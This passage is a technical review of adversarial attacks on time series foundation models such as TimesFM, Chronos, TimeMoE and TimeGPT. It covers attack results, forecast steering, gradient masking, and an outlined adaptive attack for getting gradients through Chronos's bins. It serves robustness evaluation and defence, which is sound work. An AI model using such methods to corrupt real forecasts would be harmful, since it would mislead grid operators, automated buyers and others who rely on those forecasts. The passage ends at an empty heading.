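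In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) studied the sensitivity of a single attention layer, meaning how far its output can move relative to a small change in its input. They proved that this sensitivity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For very long inputs, a different limit applies, which doesn't depend on $n$. In layers of BERT and GPT-2, sensitivity grew more slowly on ordinary text, at about $n^{1/4}$, but it grew as $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs constructed to maximise it.

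With patches of 32 values, a context of 128 values is four tokens, and a context of 512 is sixteen. Going from four tokens to sixteen would raise the sensitivity of one layer by a factor of 1.4 to 2. That doesn't suggest a large effect. However, a forecaster stacks many layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that longer contexts make attacks more damaging.

Other architectures can be more or less robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) analyses Spacetime, a model that carries a hidden state from each time step to the next. It derives an upper limit on the damage an attack can do, and this limit can grow exponentially with the length of the context if the state is unstable. If each step multiplies earlier contributions by 1.05, a value from 128 steps ago counts about 500 times as much as it did at first. If each step multiplies them by 0.9, the old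 value almost disappears, and changing every value has less than ten times the effect of changing one.

The shared architecture is weaker support for the argument than the shared training objective. Pretraining on a huge dataset doesn't seem to make models much harder to attack, at least for images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared undefended models and found that a classifier built on CLIP, a transformer pretrained on images and captions, was easier to attack at the smallest image size than any of the three convolutional networks.

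### Forecasts have no class boundary

Most of the theory is about classifiers. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) starts from the fact that a classifier divides the space of inputs into a limited number of labelled regions. Another explanation is that the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it passes too close to the real data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are spanned by the set of pictures that a network confidently classifies as, say, cats. For one ordinary network the answer is about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of a single class vary in only about 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network classifies as a cat. These theories may apply to a tabular model that predicts whether a loan will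 default, but they do not apply directly to a forecast of electricity demand, which is a number rather than a class.

The linear account doesn't need classes. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that for a linear model with weights $\beta$, the worst squared error under attack is exactly

$$\Big(|y - \beta^\top x| + \delta \sum_j |\beta_j|\Big)^2,$$

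where $\delta$ is here the largest change to any one input. If the 128-weight forecaster has an ordinary error of 0.3, a change of 0.1 per value raises its squared error from 0.09 to 0.88.

Having no decision boundary can hurt a forecaster as well as help it. If a classifier scores the correct label well above the others, a small shift in its internal scores does not change the label, whereas every shift in a forecaster's internal values changes its output. But a small shift in a forecast is only a small error, while a classifier pushed to another label gets the answer entirely wrong.

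Ribeiro and Schön also give an example in which the ordinary error falls to zero as inputs are added, while the error under attack grows without limit. This is less alarming for time series than it sounds, because each input shrinks as more are added, while the change the attacker is allowed to make stays fixed. If the inputs are rescaled to a constant size, the model becomes a plain average of many noisy readings, and changing each reading by 0.1 moves the average by 0.1, however many readings there are. Ribeiro and Schön note that other scalings give quite different results.

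A model can still be vulnerable after its inputs are rescaled if each input is only weakly related to the value it predicts. Suppose each past value equals a tenth of the future value, plus a lot of noise. To recover the future value from a weighted sum of past values, the model needs weights that add up to 10, so adding 0.1 to every input raises the forecast by 1.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

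Faint traces like these are central to the best-known rival to the linear account. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

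and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change that the budget allows,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the label, including non-robust features, which a small change to the input can reverse. On this account, an adversarial example works by changing those features.

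Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They gave each training image a random target class, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then changed the label to match. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, but a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. They then repeated the experiment, choosing each target class by a fixed rule based on the original class. A network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify normal images, but the new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classifying real images.

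One obvious candidate for such a pattern in time series is the mean of the last 12 values minus the mean of the 12 before, a crude measure of recent trend. If this difference is usually about 0.1, an attacker who can move each value by 0.1 can change it by 0.2 and turn a rise into a fall. The same attacker can't erase a daily cycle that swings by more than a standard deviation. A forecaster that relied only on the cycle would be more robust, but it would lose whatever accuracy the trend provides.

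If this account is right, attacks should transfer between forecasters, because models trained on similar data will learn the same faint patterns. Su and colleagues found partial transfer between four small forecasters, which fits this account. Pretraining on many kinds of series could make a model less vulnerable by teaching it to ignore patterns that help on only one dataset, or more vulnerable by giving it enough data to learn patterns that a smaller model would miss.

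Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a quirk of one model's weights and contain no useful pattern. A forecaster could easily have such quirks. Most real histories are fairly smooth, so a model learns little in training about how to respond to a jagged one.

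A version of the relabelling experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would perturb each history until a forecaster predicted a false future they had chosen, train a new forecaster on the perturbed histories paired with those false futures, and test it on real data. Good forecasts would suggest that the weakness comes from fragile features, while useless forecasts would suggest that it comes from quirks.

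### Continuous inputs and binning

The third premise is the least controversial for sensor data and financial records. An attacker can change some series without hacking. For example, anyone can raise a count of page views by visiting the page. Tables are a partial exception, because many of their columns hold categories.

Binning gives the original Chronos little protection, because the bins are so narrow that a change of 10% of the scale crosses about 14 of them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible model should ignore any change too small for the sensor to record, and binning does enforce something like this, but only for very small changes. Binning also obstructs the computation of gradients, which hinders some attacks but doesn't remove the harmful inputs.

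### When the forecast ought to move

A slightly altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so a robust classifier should give the same answer. Forecasts have no equivalent rule. If someone changes the latest reading of a river's level from 4.0 to 4.1 metres, the best forecast for the next hour, given that reading, may well rise by 0.1 metres. The forecast becomes less accurate, but the error comes from the altered reading rather than the model.

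Zhang and colleagues found that forecasters are most sensitive to the values closest to the forecast. A good forecaster would often show the same pattern, so this sensitivity does not by itself show a weakness. The weakness is that a forecast moves further than the altered data justify, such as by 0.64 where 0.1 would be reasonable. Running the same attack on a forecaster that repeats the last value, or the value from the same hour last week, would give a rough baseline. A defence that pushed the response well below that baseline could make the model slow to respond to real changes, such as a rising river.

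## Attacks on time series foundation models

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on pretrained forecasters. They attacked six models by changing the inputs but not the weights. Three of the six are early versions of TimesFM (200 million parameters), Moirai and Chronos. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gating network sends each token to only a few of the model's many subnetworks. UniTS was pretrained on several time series tasks, including forecasting. TabPFN-TS is a tabular model used as a forecaster. Each row of its table describes a date, and the label is the value on that date.

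Zhang and colleagues picked eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public collection for comparing forecasting models. The datasets cover road traffic, business IT, electricity demand, transformer temperatures, retail sales, weather, solar power and births. The models read 128 past values and usually forecast the next 48.

PGD ran for 300 steps on four of the models. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into bins, which blocks the gradient, so these two were tested only with query attacks. The main one, SimBA, takes a direction from a fixed list, tries a small step one way and then the other, and keeps a step if it makes the forecast worse. A step can change a single value, add a slow wave across the whole context, or add a wavelet, which raises one stretch of the series and lowers the next. Wavelets did the most damage and slow waves the least.

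The table gives the relative error deviation averaged over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest values for individual datasets in brackets. A deviation of 1 means the error has doubled.

| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
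| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| Chronos | not run | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |

TimesFM is in a class of its own. For the other three models, PGD doubled the error in only 5 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and those scores already average in budgets that let every value move by the largest amount. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues call current forecasters "alarmingly brittle". On the figures from May 2025, that describes TimesFM well and UniTS badly. (TimeMoE suffered more from queries than from gradients, which suggests that PGD missed harmful changes, so its low PGD score is weak evidence of robustness.)

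A second query attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), was the weakest of all, but the query limit severely restricted it. ZOO estimates the gradient by making a small change to one value at a time. With 128 values, 500 queries allow only three complete estimates, so ZOO takes about three steps, compared with 300 for PGD.

### Why TimesFM stands out

On the electricity data, TimesFM's clean error is 0.27 and its average score under PGD is 27, so its error under attack is roughly 7.6. This means the forecasts miss by more than seven times the average demand. A grid operator would notice errors this large immediately, but a program that buys power automatically might not.

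All four models attacked with PGD have a clean error of 0.27 or 0.28 on this dataset, so a small denominator doesn't explain TimesFM's score. The next highest score is Moirai's 0.31. No single design feature explains the difference either, because UniTS also takes patches as input, normalises each series, is trained on squared error and outputs one number per step, and TimeMoE also processes the series strictly from past to future. Nor does size explain it, because the 500-million-parameter TimesFM was less vulnerable than the 200-million-parameter one.

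A rough calculation suggests that TimesFM's outlying result on the births data is about what the linear account would predict. Suppose that births average 10,000 a day with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that the attack's limits are in standard deviations. The average limit is then 0.625 standard deviations, or 625 births, and a forecaster that repeats the last value would move by at most that much. TimesFM's error rose by about 30 times 0.02, which is 0.6 of the average level, or 6,000 births. TimesFM therefore amplified the change about tenfold, compared with 6.4 times for the toy forecaster with 128 weights of size 0.05.

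By the same calculation, TimeMoE's error rose by about 320 births, Moirai's by 180 and UniTS's by 12. These increases are all smaller than the shift in the last-value forecaster, so they need explaining as much as TimesFM's result does. The three models may average over enough of the history to damp the changes, or the attack may not have found the most damaging changes.

TimesFM's weakness may come from how it normalises its input. The first version scales the whole context by the mean and standard deviation of the first patch, which holds 32 values, so altering that patch can stretch or shrink everything after it. Zhang and colleagues' attack changes the most recent values by default, so in a context of 128 it reaches the first patch only when it alters more than 75% of the values. If this is the cause, the damage should jump when the share of altered values goes from 75% to 100%. The averaged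 scores combine these two cases, so they don't show whether it does.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the one independent check on a later version in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*. They attacked the 500-million-parameter TimesFM 2.0 on hourly energy consumption in northern Illinois, with 256 past values, a horizon of 48 and a perturbation scale of 0.2. The mean absolute error rose from 0.257 to 0.534 under the one-step gradient attack and to 0.665 under PGD. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, PGD scores 1.6, far below 33.

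However, this attack couldn't have scored 33, because it was targeted to pull the forecast towards zero, which is the average for standardised data. The $R^2$ that Ma and colleagues report (the share of the variation that the forecast explains) implies that the actual values have a variance of about 0.80, so a forecast of zero would have a mean squared error of about 0.80, assuming that the test data average zero. PGD raised the error from 0.182 to 0.673, which is most of the increase that its target allowed. The experiment confirms that a newer and larger TimesFM is vulnerable to gradient attacks, but an untargeted attack with the same budget would be needed to settle whether the extreme figures carry over.

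### Steering a forecast

For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues build the target from the model's own clean forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$ at each future step $\tau$:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau).$$

When $c = 0$, the target is the forecast turned upside down for $a = -1$, half the forecast for $a = 0.5$, and double the forecast for $a = 2$. A drift keeps $a = 1$ and sets $c(\tau) = b\tau$, so the gap between the target and the forecast grows by the same amount at each step. A local offset also keeps $a = 1$, but $c(\tau)$ is nonzero only within a chosen stretch of the horizon, such as the last quarter.

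TimesFM was the easiest to steer. PGD moved its forecast 58% of the way to the flipped target, 62% to the doubled one, 70% to the halved one and nearly 80% to a drift. It moved Moirai 32% to 64% of the way to the same targets, even though Moirai's scores under untargeted PGD were unremarkable. A forecaster can therefore look fairly robust to untargeted attacks and still be easy to push in a particular direction. Query access was often enough to do this. SimBA moved TabPFN-TS 48% to 69% of the way to every whole-forecast target except the flip, where the figure was 37%. UniTS and Chronos barely moved towards most targets, and sometimes moved away.

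Local targets were harder to reach. PGD closed 27% to 47% of the distance for TimesFM and 1% to 19% for Moirai. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth over the context and keep neighbouring steps consistent, so an attack can't easily move one segment without the rest, while nothing constrains the forecast's overall level.

There is also a more mechanical reason. A model that normalises its input has to undo this at the end, so its forecast has the form

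$$\hat{x}_\tau = \mu + s\,h_\tau(z),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the centre and scale of the context, $z$ is the normalised context and $h_\tau$ is the network's output for step $\tau$. Raising every past value by 0.3 raises $\mu$ by 0.3, leaves $z$ unchanged, and lifts every step of the forecast by 0.3. The attacker gets a shift of the whole forecast for free. To lift only the last 12 of 48 steps, the attacker must change $z$ in a way that moves 12 outputs and holds 36 still.

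Some of the published scores for local targets can't be right, though. Suppose that the target raises the last quarter of the forecast by $k$. Before the attack, the mean absolute distance from the target is $k/4$ and the mean squared distance is $k^2/4$. SimBA keeps only steps that bring the forecast closer, so if it measures closeness by squared error, the mean squared distance can't end above $k^2/4$. A mean absolute distance is never larger than the square root of the mean squared distance, so it can't end above $k/2$. The lowest possible score is therefore

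$$\frac{k/4 - k/2}{k/4} = -1.$$

If SimBA measures closeness by absolute error, the lowest possible score is 0, yet UniTS scores −5.07 for this target under SimBA. Either the attack or the scoring differed from the written procedure. The difference between whole and local targets is probably real, because it also appears in the PGD results for TimesFM and Moirai, which don't have this problem, but its reported size is unreliable.

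Zhang and colleagues also found that targeted attacks level off. Past a certain point, increasing the attack budget brings the forecast no closer to the target and sometimes leaves it further away, which they attribute to oversteering. But a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. The levelling off shows a limit of the optimiser, and a better optimiser might steer these models more precisely than these attacks did.

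### Recent values, long contexts and long horizons

Zhang and colleagues looked for the inputs that matter most by computing the gradient at each past value and recording the 25 largest. These cluster just before the forecast, as they would for most sensible forecasters. With Moirai, the same context positions also recur across datasets, possibly because of where they sit within its patches. An attacker could therefore tamper with the same few positions every time, without looking at the data.

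When the attacker could change half of the values, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, lengthening the context from 128 to 512 past values raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Longer contexts also made forecasts on clean data more accurate, so a user who looks only at clean accuracy would choose the more vulnerable setting.

The comparison changes both the input length and the number of altered values, since half of 128 is 64 and half of 512 is 256. The longer input gives an attacker who intercepts all of it more values to alter, but it doesn't help someone who has controlled a sensor for only the last 64 hours. In a linear model, four times as many altered values would raise the worst case fourfold if the weights stayed fixed, or twofold if they shrank in the usual way. The sevenfold rise exceeds both. Repeating the test with 64 altered values at both lengths would show how much of the rise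 comes from the extra access and how much from the way the model handles a long history.

Zhang and colleagues compared short, medium and long horizons (48, 480 and 720 steps for most datasets) and found that attacks usually did the most relative damage at the short one. The likely reason, which they give, is that distant forecasts are already poor, so the same added error is a smaller fraction of the total. Moirai is the exception, with much heavier damage at long horizons. The longer horizons also used a context of 256 instead of 128, which on the evidence above should have made the forecasts more vulnerable.

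### Larger and more accurate models

Under PGD, larger versions of a model tended to degrade more. The evidence is thin, with only three sizes of Moirai and two each of TimeMoE, UniTS and TimesFM, and the larger TimesFM degraded less. Zhang and colleagues attribute that exception to the larger version's weak forecasts on clean data. Chronos would have made the best test because it comes in five sizes, from 8 to 710 million parameters, but PGD couldn't run on it. Under SimBA, size made no consistent difference.

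They also conclude that the more accurate forecasters are often the more vulnerable. Again, the evidence comes mostly from TimesFM, which has the lowest average clean error and the highest scores under attack. But UniTS, the second most accurate model, was the hardest to damage with SimBA, and TabPFN-TS, the least accurate, was the second easiest. For Moirai and TabPFN-TS, the reported mean absolute error and root mean squared error on clean data are identical on all eight datasets, which can happen only if every error has the same size. The root mean squared errors were probably copied into the mean absolute error column, which would make these two models look less accurate by that measure than they are. By root mean squared error, TimesFM still comes first, UniTS second and TabPFN-TS last.

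A larger comparison, *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, though it doesn't involve adversarial attacks. *TS-Fault* fed 21 forecasters histories containing realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor or a false change of trend with gaps around it. It placed each fault where it would matter most for forecasting in general, but didn't compute it against the model under test. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three worst ratios of error on faulty histories to error on clean ones, at 555, 513 and 366.

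These ratios are weaker evidence about foundation models than they seem. The forecaster that repeats the last value has a ratio of 106, and its mean squared error under faults is 130, compared with 163 for TimesFM. Much of the difference in the ratios comes from TimesFM's lower clean error (0.52 against 1.24). Nearly all of the damage comes from faults that change the trend or spread from one series to another, while brief spikes and timing errors raised TimesFM's error by only 8%. When a fault adds a false trend to the input but leaves the true future values unchanged, following that trend is a reasonable forecast from the available data.

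None of the faults had much effect on small recurrent networks trained on each dataset, whose errors rose by 7% and 14%. One plausible reason is that such a network has learned the usual range of a single dataset and tends to keep its forecasts within it. A foundation model has to forecast series of any size and slope, so it must be able to follow its context to unfamiliar values. This flexibility may explain some of its sensitivity to faults.

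Zhao and colleagues report that, across the 21 models, those that are more accurate on clean data tend to be less robust. The most accurate model, a small network called N-BEATS, still ranks seventh for robustness by median damage, and Moirai ranks tenth. The tendency in their data doesn't force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

### Attack transfer between forecasters

An attacker without access to a commercial forecaster's internals might compute a perturbation on a public model and use it against the commercial one. This works to some extent between small forecasters. Su and colleagues cite work by Mode and Hoque, whose gradient attacks transferred between convolutional and recurrent networks.

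Zhang and colleagues report in the December 2025 abstract that attacks transfer weakly between foundation models, and conclude that the failures are specific to each model. The abstract gives no figure, so a transferred perturbation might do no more damage than random noise of the same size, or it might do, say, a third of the damage of a direct attack. The difference would matter to a company that sells forecasts.

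Quirks of each model's weights explain weak transfer between forecasters better than a shared reliance on the same predictive but fragile patterns. But differences in how foundation models split and scale the input could also weaken transfer. A perturbation fitted to the edges of 32-value patches could lose its effect on a model that processes one value at a time, even if both models had learned the same patterns.

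The practical protection is modest because an attacker can query the commercial model directly. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT. At that rate, an attack that needs 500 queries costs about $5.

### TimeGPT and forecasters built from language models

Liu et al. (AISTATS 2025) attacked three kinds of forecaster without using gradients. LLMTime writes past values as strings of digits and has an ordinary language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa or Mistral) continue them. Time-LLM keeps a language model frozen and trains a small module to convert time series into the model's internal representations and back. Nixtla's TimeGPT was trained only on time series, so it is the only one of the three that is a time series foundation model in the sense used here.

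In this attack, directional gradient approximation (DGA), the attacker submits the history with small trial changes and uses the resulting forecasts to estimate which direction of change would push the forecast towards a chosen target. The attacker then perturbs the history in that direction, within the budget. DGA needs neither the model's weights nor the true future, so it works on GPT-4 and TimeGPT, which outsiders can reach only through a paid service. DGA did much more harm than random noise, which rules out the simplest explanation, that language models are just bad at handling messy numbers.

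Ma and colleagues later reran DGA on three energy datasets and added TimesFM 2.0. These are the increases in mean absolute error:

| Dataset | TimeGPT | Time-LLM | TimesFM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 28% | 43% | 32% |
| Energy use, northern Illinois | 59% | 16% | 65% |
| Electricity use, Romania | 175% | 33% | 91% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the context ranged from 168 to 720 values and the horizon from 24 to 48. Time-LLM's percentages on the last two datasets are also low partly because its clean forecasts were poor. On the Romanian data, the attack raised Time-LLM's error from 0.403 to 0.534 and TimeGPT's from 0.154 to 0.423, so Time-LLM was still less accurate than TimeGPT after the attack.

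Still, the results extend the evidence beyond Zhang and colleagues' six models to a commercial product. On the Illinois data, DGA added 0.168 to TimesFM's error, while PGD, which had access to the weights, added 0.408. This suggests that hiding the weights would prevent more than half of the damage. Better query attacks would narrow that gap. One recent example, *TSFAdv*, presented at ICML 2026, concentrates its queries on the frequencies to which a forecaster is most sensitive. With 200 queries per attack, it distorted the forecasts of seven architectures substantially more than existing methods did. The paper doesn't name a foundation model among its targets, so it is unknown how much the attack would improve on SimBA or DGA against one.

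### The newest releases

Two master's projects at San José State University attacked TimesFM 2.5, the release before TimesFM-3. Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, split a context of 1,024 electricity readings into four segments and perturbed only the one with the largest gradients. PGD and two simpler gradient attacks each corrupted the forecasts for all four series that Achar tried. Nagabhushan (2026), in *Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model*, also used PGD on electricity data. Both Achar and Nagabhushan aimed to repair the model afterwards, and their headline figures measure the repair. The projects show that TimesFM 2.5 is vulnerable to gradient attacks on electricity data, but not whether it is more or less vulnerable than the version with the extreme scores.

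There appear to be no published adversarial attacks on Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM-3 or Timestral. This is a large gap, because someone choosing a forecaster today would consider these models first. Results on Chronos-2's predecessor are a particularly poor guide to its robustness, because Chronos-2 no longer has the bins that kept PGD from running on the earlier model.

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 also take several related series as input together, so an attacker could alter one series to change the forecast of another. This was not tested in these experiments. For example, a shop's sales forecast might use the local temperature, and an attacker who can't change the sales records may be able to change the temperature feed. Checking the sales history would not reveal the attack.

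## Models that resist gradients but not other attacks

Some models score well under PGD only because PGD fails to find the harmful changes, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a model rounds its input to the nearest whole number, almost any tiny change to the input leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Yet raising the input from 3.4 to 3.6 raises the output from 3 to 4. A truly robust model has no very harmful changes within the budget for any attack to find.

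*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. In some of the seven, a rounding step or a numerical error made the gradient unusable. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed from run to run, and others chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

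*Keep It Real* (2025) gives a more recent example. It tests two defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One did well against attackers who computed gradients through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks. The other stayed fairly accurate under every attack. Attacks that used its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected when a defence doesn't mask its gradients.

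### The warning signs

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, and can also use the gradients. If a query attack does more damage than PGD, then PGD isn't working properly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this "strong evidence for gradient masking". They recommend comparing the attacks on each input, because an average can hide cases where only the query attack succeeds. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this test to a range of classifiers, and PGD was stronger than the gradient-free attack on all but one type.

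Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- Random changes succeed where PGD fails.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the damage.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't break the model.

It is easy to check whether an attack without limits succeeds on a forecaster that rescales its input. Such an attack should always cause an enormous error, because multiplying every past value by 1,000 makes the forecast about 1,000 times too large.

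Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these five signs don't cover every case, so a model that shows none of them may still have masked gradients. A model can also show one of the signs without having masked gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a random search that did more damage than the best white-box attack to an adversarially trained image model, although such models usually have usable gradients. When a query attack does better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has therefore missed some adversarial examples, but masked gradients may not be the reason.

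To find out why a model resists gradient attacks but not others, researchers need an adaptive attack. They work out what might stop the standard attack on that model and change the attack to suit. This is easy to do badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same problem in privacy research. Some defences against the reconstruction of training data change the gradients that attackers use, and simple adjustments to the attacks recovered much more of the data.

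### TimeMoE

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gradient-free attack SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than the gradient-based attack PGD on all eight datasets, which is the main warning sign that a model resists only gradient attacks. The relative error deviation was 0.80 under SimBA and 0.20 under PGD on transformer temperatures, 0.71 and 0.08 on retail sales, and 0.41 and 0.04 on weather. The same PGD attack was not weak in general, since it did about 15 times as much damage as SimBA to TimesFM.

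PGD's failure is clearer in the targeted attacks. When the target was half the clean forecast, SimBA moved TimeMoE's forecast 60% of the way to the target, while PGD left it 13% further from the target than at the start.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gating network, which assigns tokens to experts, disrupts the flow of gradients. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Time-MoE*, give enough detail to see how this could happen. Leaving out some normalisation, each mixture layer turns a token's representation $u$ into

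$$h = u + g_0(u)\,E_0(u) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} s_i(u)\,E_i(u).$$

Here $E_0$ is an expert that every token uses, $g_0$ is its weight, and $s_i$ is the probability that the gating network assigns to expert $i$. The layer keeps only the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities. All these functions have usable gradients, and the first term bypasses the experts, so the gating can't block the gradient completely.

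The only discrete step is the choice of the top $K$ experts. When a small change to the input makes expert $a$ overtake expert $b$, the output jumps by about $s\,(E_a(u) - E_b(u))$, where $s$ is the probability assigned to each of the two experts at that point. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. TimeMoE treats each past value as a separate token and chooses experts for it in every layer, so there may be many such jumps close to an input of 128 values. A query attack only compares outputs, so it measures the effect of a jump like that of any other change.

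The evidence from images doesn't favour this explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues support it by citing *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022), which found that vision transformers with experts made fewer errors under attack than ordinary ones using the same amount of computation. But Puigcerver and colleagues present this as real robustness. Their gradient attacks changed which experts the model used, in one layer for about half of the choices, and the model still kept its advantage. They infer that experts competing for the same input give similar outputs, in which case the jumps are small and PGD should work. They relied on gradient attacks, however, so their main experiments can't rule out masking either. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives more direct evidence that PGD works, as it cut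 the accuracy of the experts to below 4% on CIFAR-10.

The attack code could also be at fault. TimeMoE forecasts in blocks of 1, 8, 32 or 64 steps, so a 48-step forecast may take several passes, each using the output of the one before. If the code dropped the gradient between passes, PGD would miss part of the effect of each change to the input. Running both attacks on the versions of the model that Shi and colleagues trained without routing would be a good test. If PGD beats SimBA on those, the routing is probably the cause.

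*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that a model can have some real robustness even if its gradients are masked. TimeMoE shows little sign of such robustness. SimBA, an attack that doesn't use gradients, damaged TimeMoE more than it did Moirai, Chronos or UniTS.

### UniTS

PGD did more damage to UniTS than SimBA did on every dataset, as expected without gradient masking, but the damage was still modest. This is better evidence of robustness than TimeMoE's low PGD score.

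The targeted results are a reason for caution, because when the target was half the clean forecast, both attacks moved UniTS's forecasts further from the target, PGD by 76% and SimBA by 40%. Whatever fault produced the impossible scores for local targets may have caused this too, and it could also have lowered the untargeted scores.

Zhang and colleagues credit UniTS's multi-task pretraining. They cite *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which found that image models trained on several tasks at once were harder to attack. This is partly to be expected, because a single change that has to spoil several outputs must compromise between them. The image models also resisted attacks on individual tasks better, which is more relevant to UniTS because an attacker only has to spoil its forecast.

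It is unclear whether this explains UniTS, because UniTS also differs from the other forecasters in architecture, size and training data. TimeMoE is a partial counterexample, since Shi and colleagues describe its training as multi-task too, although all of its tasks are forecasts over different horizons. A direct test would be to train a second UniTS on forecasting alone and attack both.

### Chronos and the smooth stand-in

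Zhang and colleagues left Chronos and TabPFN-TS out of the PGD tests because they consider standard gradient attacks impractical on models that use bins. Standard PGD is impractical on Chronos, but an adaptive attacker would modify the attack.

Chronos has two discrete steps. At the input, it assigns each past value to a bin, then looks up a learned vector for that bin. At the output, it draws each future bin at random from probabilities that the network computes. The network between these steps is smooth, and so are the probabilities.

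When a model includes a rounding step, Athalye and colleagues keep it to compute the output but replace it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a model rounds $x$ to the nearest 0.1 and squares the result. At $x = 0.52$ the output is 0.25 and the true gradient is zero. If the attacker treats the derivative of the rounding step as 1, the gradient is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the attacker increases $x$ to raise the output. A step of 0.1 takes $x$ to 0.62 and the output to 0.36.

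In Chronos the bin selects a vector, so the stand-in has to produce a vector too. An attacker could interpolate between neighbouring bins. If a scaled value $z$ lies between the bin centres $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$, whose vectors are $e_k$ and $e_{k+1}$, the stand-in is

$$\tilde e(z) = e_k + \frac{z - c_k}{c_{k+1} - c_k}\,(e_{k+1} - e_k).$$

The slope of a blend of neighbouring vectors shows the attacker how the vector changes as $z$ rises. If neighbouring vectors differ erratically, the attacker can blend more of them to get a steadier slope.

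Random sampling isn't much of an obstacle either. An attacker who wants a particular forecast can feed it to the network as though Chronos had already sampled it, and adjust the past values to make each of the forecast's bins more probable. These probabilities have ordinary gradients once the stand-in is in place.

Thermometer encoding is a close precedent from image research. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. An earlier attack, built for this discrete code, left a classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 0% under the same perturbation limit, and to 1% under half that limit, by using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. The attack was many times less effective when they also used the approximation to compute the model's output.

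The method also works on models that use randomness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a detector that shifts its input by a random whole number of positions. The adaptive attack used a stand-in for the shift and averaged the gradient over ten random draws. In most cases, it lowered the detector's score by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD did.

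Random draws may have weakened the query attack on Chronos as well. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. SimBA keeps a step if the forecast gets worse, but Chronos's forecasts vary between runs on the same input. Even the mean of 100 sampled futures varies by about a tenth of their spread, which could easily exceed the effect of one small step. Unless Zhang and colleagues fixed the random seed, SimBA would have kept some useless steps and discarded some useful ones. Chronos's low score may therefore understate the damage even a query attack could do.

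### TabPFN-TS

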